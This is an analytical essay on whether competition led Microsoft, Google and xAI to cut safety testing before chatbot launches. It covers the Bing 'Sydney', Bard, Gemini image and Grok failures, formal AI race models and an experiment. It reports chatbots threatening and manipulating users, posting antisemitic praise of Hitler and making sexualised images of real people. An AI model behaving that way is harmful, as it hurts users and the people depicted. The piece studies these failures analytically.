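# Do rushed chatbot launches show that competition makes AI companies cut safety testing?

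## The four launches and the claim they are used to support

Between February 2023 and January 2026, three technology companies released chatbots or new chatbot features while trying to catch or overtake a competitor, and each product failed publicly. The chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine insulted and threatened some users. Google advertised its chatbot, Bard, with an answer containing a factual error. A year later, when Bard had been renamed Gemini, Google suspended a feature that drew historically inaccurate pictures of people. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Adolf Hitler in July 2025 and produced sexualised images of real people the following winter.

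Many people cite these launches as evidence that competition makes AI developers test their systems less than they should. The idea is years older than the launches. About a week before the first of them, Bing chat and Bard, Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* warned that pressure to beat competitors could override the industry's promises to release AI responsibly.

### What a chatbot is and how companies test one

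A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words in sequence. *Try Bard and share your feedback*, by the Google executives Hsiao and Collins (2023), describes it as a prediction engine that writes a reply to a prompt one word at a time, choosing from the words likely to come next but not always the most likely one. This process doesn't check whether the finished sentence is true, so these models can state falsehoods fluently. Hsiao and Collins gave the example of Bard getting the scientific name of a common houseplant wrong in an otherwise convincing list.

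A chatbot combines such a model with a good deal of other software. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the company's safety work, describes the parts of Bing's chatbot. When a user typed a message, Bing sent the model that message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a standing set of instructions, which Microsoft called the metaprompt and most developers now call the system prompt. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screened messages and replies for harmful content. A fault can therefore lie in the model, the instructions or the surrounding code, and a company can introduce one without releasing a new model.

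One form of testing before release is red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Microsoft dates its first red-teaming to the late summer of 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI staff attacked GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the new Bing, with no safeguards switched on. A second team then attacked Bing itself in many rounds before the public preview, while other testers used it without hostile intent to look for weaknesses.

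Red-teaming turns up examples of bad behaviour but gives little idea of how common it is. To measure that, developers run evaluations, which are standardised tests that produce a score. Microsoft's experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, and a second program played the user in those conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the transcripts, using guidelines that the experts had refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones. Microsoft used the labels to calculate how well Bing avoided harmful content. The description dates from April 2023, two months after the launch, and includes a start date for the red-teaming but not for this measurement work.

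Companies also run internal trials and small public ones. Google asked its employees to try Bard shortly before opening it to the public, according to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Mollman (2023) reported in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that Microsoft had been testing an earlier chat feature, codenamed Sydney, in India since late 2020. Some companies have a review board or similar group that judges whether a product is ready. In 2022, Google had a "responsible innovation" group whose job was to uphold the company's AI principles, and products received readiness scores in categories such as child safety and fairness.

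Developers often publish their test results and known risks in a system card (or model card). xAI released Grok 4 without one, as Harvey (2025) pointed out the next day in *Everything to Know About Grok 4*.

### Race dynamics and testing compression

"Race dynamics" is the claim that developers who fear being beaten take more risk than they would without rivals. A company that is careless by habit, and would be just as careless without rivals, is not evidence for this claim.

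The fear should be strongest at a laggard, meaning a company that is behind the leader in a given product or market, or believes it is. A company can be a laggard in one market and a leader in another. In February 2023, Microsoft was far behind Google in search, but its investment in OpenAI gave it access to the technology behind ChatGPT, which had captured public attention since its release the previous November. Google led in search but had no public chatbot. Each company therefore had reason to think it was behind.

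"Testing compression" means that a company shortens its pre-release testing, narrows its scope or lowers the pass mark, compared with its own earlier practice or plan. Launch speed alone does not establish this, because a company that began testing early can launch quickly without cutting any tests, and one that launches late may still have cut some.

Bloomberg reported that in December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, told the responsible innovation group that compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. Child safety still required a score of 100 percent. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias in its products, she said a product might not have to reach 99 percent, and "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch. Her remark at the meeting shows a willingness to accept lower scores, but comparing Bard's actual fairness score with those of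 earlier products would give better evidence that Google lowered its pass mark.

### The launches

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February as a preview for desktop computers, with a waiting list (Microsoft, 2023). This was a limited release, the usual term for a launch that a company restricts by waiting list, country or usage cap, or labels an "experiment" or "preview". Bass (2023) reported that Microsoft hoped to gain ground on its rival, Google, by being first to offer conversational answers in search. On 14 February Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, talked with the chatbot for about two hours. It told him that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Roose (2023) described the exchange two days later in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. The chatbot also compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot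 and Stalin. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of use, Microsoft wrote that the problems arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, but O'Brien wrote in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that the Associated Press had received defensive replies after only a handful. Microsoft soon capped the length of conversations.

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft's event. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, opened it to "trusted testers" and promised wider access within weeks. The same day, Google posted an advertisement on Twitter in which Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken the first such picture in 2004. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger), the Reuters report that made the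 mistake widely known, places it in the advertisement. Some retellings place it instead in Google's live presentation in Paris on 8 February, when the advertisement had already been online for two days. Google replied that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was "kicking off this week" with outside testers. The public in the United States and Britain could sign up for Bard from 21 March, six weeks after the advertisement, and Google called the product an experiment. By then Bard's rivals were both ChatGPT and Bing, and Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot*, described Bard as Google's attempt to counter Microsoft's early lead.

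The third case is the image generator in Google's chatbot. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote on 23 February 2024 that the feature had launched three weeks earlier. The chatbot was called Bard until Google renamed it Gemini on 8 February, and its main rival was still ChatGPT. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that the feature drew a racially diverse group when asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and added non-white figures to pictures of America's Founding Fathers. Google suspended the generation of images of people on 22 February. Raghavan mentioned neither a competitor nor a deadline in explaining the failure, so any link to a race needs other evidence.

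xAI entered the market late. Musk founded it in 2023 to compete with laboratories that had a head start of years, and by the summer of 2025 it was in what Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) called an accelerating race with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Over the 4 July weekend xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounted. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk presented Grok 4, a new model, late the next day. The posts are sometimes blamed on a rushed Grok 4, but they came before it. xAI's apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* dates to the night of Friday 11 July, blamed an update to other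 code, and the company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

Grok's second failure began in December 2025, when xAI built its image-editing tools into X, which let every account holder alter photographs. Users asked Grok to "undress" real women or put them in sexual poses, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors. Grok had long trailed ChatGPT in the app stores, and in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin described months of pressure inside the company to make it more popular.

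| Product | Release | Main rival at the time | Public failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat | 7 February 2023, limited preview | Google, the leader in search | Hostile and amorous "Sydney" conversations, mid-February 2023 |
| Bard | Announced 6 February 2023; opened to US and UK users 21 March 2023 | OpenAI's ChatGPT; Microsoft's Bing | False claim about a telescope in an advertisement of 6 February, reported 8 February 2023 |
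| Gemini, images of people | Start of February 2024 | ChatGPT | Historically false depictions; feature paused 22 February 2024 |
| Grok on X | New instructions over the weekend of 4 July 2025; Grok 4 followed on 9 July | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Antisemitic posts, 8 July 2025 |
| Grok image editing on X | December 2025 | ChatGPT | Sexualised edits of real people's photos, December 2025 to January 2026 |

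### Five claims in one

People who cite these launches to argue against competition usually treat five separate claims as one. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and a launch that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

1. Competition moved the launch date. The best evidence would be a company's plans from before and after a rival's move. News reports from the time are full of words like "racing" and "scrambling", but those are mostly reporters' descriptions. Dates can be suggestive, as when Google announced Bard a day before Microsoft's event, yet they cannot tell us when either company would have launched if left alone.

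2. The earlier date cut testing. This is the claim of testing compression, and it calls for records of how long the tests ran, what they covered and what score counted as a pass, with an earlier product or plan for comparison. Outsiders seldom see such records. They more often see a pre-launch warning, a documented objection about a system's readiness that reached the company before public release. A warning proves that somebody thought the product unready. It does not prove that anyone skipped a test, and it may even come from a test that did its job.

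3. Less testing caused the failure. Here the question is whether the missing test would have caught the fault, and whether the company would then have fixed it. A few more two-hour conversations with Bing before February 2023 might well have exposed Sydney. It is harder to say what extra testing would have done for Grok in July 2025, because xAI had told it to be less politically correct on purpose. Tests might have shown how far it would go, but they could not have settled how far Musk wanted it to go.

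4. The failure was too cheap to deter a repeat. A company has a financial reason to wait only if the expected extra cost of failure from launching early exceeds the gain from launching early, which may be called the deterrence condition. Suppose an early launch adds ten percentage points to the chance of a failure that would cost $1 billion. The expected extra cost is $100 million, and a company that expects to gain $300 million by going first will go first. Testing this claim means looking at money, users and regulators, and also at what the same companies did at their next launch.

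5. The same will hold for dangerous systems. No chatbot launch can show this directly. All the failures in the table came to light within weeks, mostly because users posted what they saw, and the companies could change or switch off the product afterwards. An AI system that helped someone build a weapon, or did damage nobody noticed for months, might allow no such correction. That could make developers more careful than they were with chatbots, or it could leave the same habits in place with more at stake. Choosing between those two expectations takes evidence about how companies treat severe risks, which an embarrassing advertisement for Bard does not supply.

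## The view that competition makes developers cut testing

People who hold this view usually argue that even an AI developer that values safety can release a product it knows needs more testing, because a company that waits will lose customers to one that doesn't. Its rival reasons the same way, so both test less than they would like, and neither gains an advantage because both save about the same amount of time. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each party makes a sensible choice given what the others are doing, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had held back.

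According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), one AI company would reduce its testing to release sooner, and the others would do the same to keep their positions. When a competitor announced a breakthrough, companies would rush out their own releases, often cutting short the safety evaluations they had planned.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international panel of experts, makes the milder claim that a developer that delays a model for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The experts add that even a monopolist would have too little incentive to test for harm and prevent it, because much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company.

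OpenAI's own charter expresses concern that the late stages of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the charter in arguing that companies should cooperate on safety research. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply the argument to countries, warning that an American attempt to reach AGI before China risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated AI risks and could revise their ratings after reading one another's comments. One anonymous participant made revisions after concluding that some very severe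 harms could come from cutting corners on safety and from pressure to deploy, though this was not a finding of the panel.

When Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a race was starting that day and that Microsoft would move fast. Later that year, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, quoted the remark and noted that within weeks the chatbot was threatening users. They compared the launch with older industrial cases. Ford, under pressure from foreign carmakers, planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, hurrying to match Airbus, added flight-control software to an aircraft without adequate testing or pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. Nadella's remark shows that Microsoft saw itself in a contest with Google,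 but it doesn't show whether Microsoft dropped any test to win.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the argument as a mathematical model. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute first published it as a report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. It remains a standard reference for people who model AI races.

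Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.6 has a 60 percent chance of a successful, profitable AI and a 40 percent chance of a disaster.

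Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity can represent how much worse it is to come second than first.

Now suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *d*. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing the race. If it chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up has two options:

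- It can stand aside. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut the leader. To make up the gap, it must choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*. It then wins the race and succeeds with roughly that probability, so its expected payoff is about *s* − *d*.

Undercutting is worthwhile if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *se* > *d*. The leader is therefore secure only if its safety level is no higher than *d*/*e*. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result, in which the leader chooses *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more.

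If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. The runner-up can then expect 0.3 whether it undercuts the leader or stands aside, so it gains nothing by cutting its precautions further. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. The teams are equally capable and understand the danger equally well in both cases, so the risk is higher only because coming second is worse.

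In this version of the race, the leader takes risks as well as the runner-up, because the leader knows what the runner-up would do if it didn't. The leader becomes more dangerous as its lead narrows.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. If no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level. If each knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk than strong ones. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

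| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information usually makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that can see a rival close behind knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Without that information, a team can't tell whether the cut would change the result, but it still knows that the cut would make its own AI more dangerous if it won. But when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own.

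Adding teams raises the risk when teams know no one's capability, including their own, and when they know everyone's. When each team knows only its own, the effect depends on how much capability matters. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from about 19 to 44 percent. If capabilities range from 0 to 5, the same change lowers it from 3 percent to just over 1 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

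Chatbot makers are closest to the case in which all teams know each other's capabilities, because they publish benchmark scores and anyone can try a competitor's product. But the model describes a single race with one winner, in which a disaster leaves every team with nothing, whereas a company that releases a rude chatbot can apologise and fix it. Nobody has measured *d* or *e* for Microsoft or Google, so the formulas are best read as an explanation of why careful people might cut precautions.

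### Market structure

Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as fixed, but *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for making it safe. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause disaster when it does.

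They also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that size, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explained that a firm may as well try to win because the others are racing and a catastrophe would hurt it just as much if it stayed out. Bueno de Mesquita added that this could explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in the technology. Rules that bound every firm would remove the pressure to keep up.

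In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the danger depends on the market. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough for both speed and precautions. This is harder to apply to chatbots because Microsoft and Google were two of the richest companies in the world in 2023, so money for testers is very unlikely to have been their main constraint. If either was short of anything, it was probably time, and a larger budget can only partly make up for that.

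Economic models differ on how the number of rivals affects risk-taking. In an earlier model of competition to develop dangerous technologies, Polborn (2025) found that adding a second competitor makes the field more reckless, but adding more after that makes it less so. How much risk the players take in that model depends only on the most reckless of them. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the difference comes from the models' assumptions and not from rival schools of thought. We therefore can't infer how hard chatbot companies were racing from how many there were. In both models, though, a developer with a rival takes more risk than a developer without one.

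Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two reasons companies rush: each wants to win, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. The calculation covers a future "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research spending, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. Removing the contest for first place closes more than 90 percent of this gap in risk, even if each company still bears only part of the danger. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap.

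These numbers are limited as evidence because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the racing companies would put half their computing power into research, the speed the scenario assumed from the start. They are an estimate of how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, not a measurement of how strong it is among real companies.

### When racing persists

In some models, rivals don't have to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm can race at full speed or "pace", which means staying level with safety research.

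The outcome depends on the size of the shared danger, which Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks as the rival improves, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There are three ranges:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Lasting restraint by both firms isn't.
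- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a hazard of 0.9, near the top of the middle range, for a firm with a small lead. If its rival will race whatever happens, the leader races too, because it can expect 0.3448 for each unit of current profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. If the rival would slow down after catching up, both firms do better by pacing. The same hazard can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

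Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide a new model for a fixed period before deploying it. A firm that secretly speeds up can use that period to build a lead that its rival discovers too late to erase. If the period is long enough, pacing breaks down. They conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator.

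Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, teams make one choice and can't respond to each other afterwards, so knowing that a rival is close can only increase the temptation to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, and the threat of a renewed race can deter cheating. Chatbot companies compete repeatedly, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better. But they see each other's released products and not the tests behind them, so a company that wanted to match a rival's caution would have trouble telling how cautious the rival had been.

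The model also implies that firms have little reason to hold back with ordinary chatbots. The two firms in it show restraint because a disaster would ruin both of them. When Bing's chatbot insulted its users, this didn't endanger Google's business and might even have helped it. If the shared hazard is close to zero, the firms are in the lowest range, where racing is the better strategy. More dangerous systems could fall into a higher range, so firms that race to release chatbots won't necessarily race to release those systems.

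### An experiment with 338 people

All of this is theory, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

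Each participant played a company in a technological race and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward 1 step, and an Unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. The table shows the earnings from a round in the experiment's currency, and 100 units were worth £2.

| Participant's choice | Competitor chooses Safe | Competitor chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
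| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Only winners could suffer a setback, which made them lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

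The prize is so large relative to the other payoffs that a small risk can raise expected earnings considerably, as long as the competitor doesn't respond. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the competitor always plays Safe. A participant who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. A participant who plays Unsafe once wins and earns 110.4. Even in the group with the 90 percent maximum, one Unsafe round in nine brings a risk of only 10 percent, so the expected earnings are about 99 units.

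Participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. The rate was 64 percent in the group with the lowest maximum risk and 56 percent in each of the other two. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, contrary to the prediction Fernández Domingos and Han registered before the experiment. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

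The findings about competition come from analyses that the researchers devised afterwards. The clearest finding is that participants copied each other. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the competitor had just chosen Unsafe as when the competitor had chosen Safe.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (*p* = 0.048). When first-round choices were excluded, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates were reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

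The experiment also had no group that developed the technology alone, so it can't show that competition made people less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this, and they warn against treating the links between one round and the next as cause and effect. The participants were online volunteers playing for a few pounds, with no engineers to warn them and no customers to lose. The experiment does support the narrower point that once one side takes risks, the other tends to follow.

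### Does the chatbot market have a single prize?

Much of this theory assumes that coming first is worth far more than coming second. Armstrong and colleagues assume one winner, and the losers get nothing from its success when enmity is 1. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also assume that reaching AGI first is enormously valuable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. This result depends on a nearly winner-take-all prize. The 100 units in the experiment work the same way. In Gan's model, the prize is only part of what each company has at stake. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final prize, and both firms earn profits for as long as they avoid disaster.

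Chatbots look more like that last case. Microsoft offered conversational search before Google did, yet a year later the main rival to Google's chatbot was still ChatGPT. Leads in quality can also be very short. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a widely used index. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and took the top position. Meanwhile, Moonshot's better model had not won it the whole market, and the company had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted the model.

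In the precipice model, a market that several companies can share has low enmity, which lets the leader take more safety precautions. A company with a lead of 0.3 can be completely safe if enmity is 0.3 or less. This weakens the case that chatbot companies *had* to cut testing. It doesn't show how they behaved, because executives act on what they believe about the market. A manager who thought in early 2023 that users would settle permanently on one chatbot had a reason to hurry, even if that belief was wrong.

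### What the view predicts about the launches

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that competition can lead to earlier deployment and less evaluation but doesn't always reduce safety. Legal liability, cooperation, the commercial value of a reliable product and the chance that others will find out who cut corners can all change the outcome, so the effect has to be shown in each setting. The view implies four predictions about the chatbot launches that evidence could contradict.

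If this view is right, companies should time their launches in response to rivals' launches, and their internal plans should show it. A short interval between two launches can mislead, however. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3, but nobody can train and test a leading model that quickly, so Opus 5 must have been almost ready. Some commentators suspect that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such moments, though no public evidence confirms it.

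This view predicts that companies that are behind will take more risk. When the teams in the precipice model know only their own capability, the weaker ones choose less safety, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium the firm that is behind always races. If the view is right, Google should have accepted more risk after ChatGPT appeared than before, and xAI should have accepted more than the companies it was chasing. A leader with a close rival should also cut its precautions, and a company with a secure lead should be the most patient.

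The argument is about companies that would prefer to test more. If it explains a rushed launch, we would expect to find that someone inside the company warned that the product wasn't ready, and that managers overruled the warning because of a competitor. If nobody objected, carelessness or an unforeseeable fault becomes the better explanation. If managers overruled an objection for a reason unrelated to rivals, such as the owner's taste in humor, competition doesn't explain the decision either.

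If competition makes developers cut testing, the penalties for a failed launch should be too small, compared with the gain from launching early, to deter companies from rushing. Companies whose chatbots failed should then have lost little money and few users, faced little legal trouble, and launched their next products just as quickly. If a company suffered heavy penalties and then slowed down, that would count against the idea that competition leaves developers no choice.

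## Views that explain the launches differently

Microsoft and OpenAI argue that some faults appear only when the public uses a system, so an early release is itself a test. Others blame the failed launches on the individual company's leaders, their beliefs or the way it handles complaints, rather than on competition. Anthropic argues that customers reward safety. If so, competition can give companies a reason to test more.

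### Learning by release

"Learning by release" means putting a system in users' hands early because some faults appear only in real use. Microsoft's Satya Nadella defended Bing's chatbot this way in a June 2023 interview with *Wired*. According to an Ars Technica article about the interview, reproduced by Hong Kong's computer emergency response team (HKCERT), he said Microsoft held the chatbot back at first to build a "safety harness" but knew it couldn't do all the alignment (making the system behave as people want) in a laboratory. "You have to align it in the world and not in some simulation," he said.

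Microsoft had made the same argument in February. The day after Roose's conversation with Sydney, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the columnist that these were things that "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*). In its post on the first week, Microsoft wrote that people in more than 169 countries were trying the preview and that 71 percent of their ratings of its answers were positive.

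Part of the case for public previews is that they reveal rare faults that testers would probably miss. If a fault occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, testers who hold 1,000 conversations have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, while a preview with a million conversations should produce about 100 examples. Users also do things that testers don't think of. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020 and later wrote that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. It also found weaknesses in its existing evaluations.

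OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* turns this experience into a general policy, "iterative deployment". OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with great caution as practice and initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects gradual progress and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release, disputes this history. He thinks GPT-2 deserved caution and that OpenAI's handling of it was consistent with iterative deployment. If he's right, a company can learn from releasing its systems without releasing them quickly.

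Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt a technology whose harms it doesn't yet understand. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, found that faster adoption is generally favoured when regulators can learn about harms only from real use, because the harms come to light sooner. The argument is stronger if adoption can be reversed. Economic Policy's summary of the research, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess in advance. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume that society learns about risks over time, but in their model it is best to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. They add that firms won't choose the best pace if other people bear some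 of the damage.

Bing fits Gans's argument fairly well, because Microsoft could cap the length of conversations within days. But Scott's word "impossible" is too strong. He told Roose that the vast majority of conversations in testing were shorter and more focused than Roose's. Microsoft's explanation was that long sessions can confuse the model about which question it's answering, and that the model sometimes copies the user's tone. Testers can find a fault like that by keeping one conversation going for long enough, without running a million of them.

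Microsoft did learn from the preview that people wanted such conversations. The company wrote that users were treating the chat feature as "social entertainment", a use it hadn't fully foreseen. This defence is more modest than Scott's and more convincing, because testers in a laboratory could have found Sydney but may not have known to look.

A company learns from a release only if someone with the authority to act on complaints reads them. The view that companies learn this way would be even more convincing if Microsoft had learned from its earlier trial in India. On 23 November 2022, a user there wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had said "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled the ones that alarmed people in February. Semafor also reported complaints from early testers and wrote that Microsoft had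 apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

A company can release a chatbot early both to learn from users and to compete with rivals, since the same preview brings in feedback and customers. We can judge which motive mattered more by how the company expands the release. If it wants to learn, it should admit as many users as it needs to find faults, fix those faults, and only then admit more, on roughly the same schedule whatever its rivals do. If it widens access because a competitor has launched, while known faults remain unfixed, it is racing, even if it also learns something.

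The argument also explains some launches better than others. Google could have found the error in its Bard advertisement without the public's help by looking up the telescope. xAI made Grok's image editing available to every account holder on X, which is hard to describe as a limited trial.

### The character of the company

Competition alone doesn't easily explain why AI companies in the same market behave differently. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic partly because he thought OpenAI wasn't paying enough attention to safety, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). His decision makes sense only if a company's leaders can choose how careful to be. But TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that while at OpenAI he also worried that market incentives could undermine safety as models grew more powerful.

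The philosopher Patrick Lin makes a similar argument about AI research as a whole. He told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, that competition is good but an arms race is bad, and that avoiding an arms race requires developing the right culture first. In his view, the AI community lacks a cohesive culture because its members come from so many fields.

Grok's antisemitic posts are the best case for this explanation. Days before the posts, xAI had told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI wasn't matching a less polite chatbot from a competitor, and the instruction suited Musk's own views. Competition may still have played a part, because a company that enters a crowded market late has to offer something different, and one way to attract attention is a chatbot that says what others won't. Without records of why xAI changed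 the instructions, we can't tell how much the change reflected Musk's views and how much it reflected commercial strategy.

The argument that company character explains Microsoft's launch rests on the company's weak internal process. The user in India complained about Sydney's behavior a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the rush that ChatGPT set off can't explain that behavior. It could explain why Microsoft didn't deal with the problem in the ten weeks between ChatGPT's release and Bing's launch, but it's also possible that nobody responsible for Bing saw the complaint.

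Two comparisons could separate the effect of a company's character from the effect of competition. The first is between companies at the same time. If they face similar pressure and some fail much more often than others, character is the more likely reason. The second follows one company as its rivals come closer or fall behind. If its testing gets worse when a rival catches up and improves when it has a secure lead, competition is the more likely reason. A failure with no close rival, such as that of Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016, would point to character, as would a careful launch by a company under heavy pressure.

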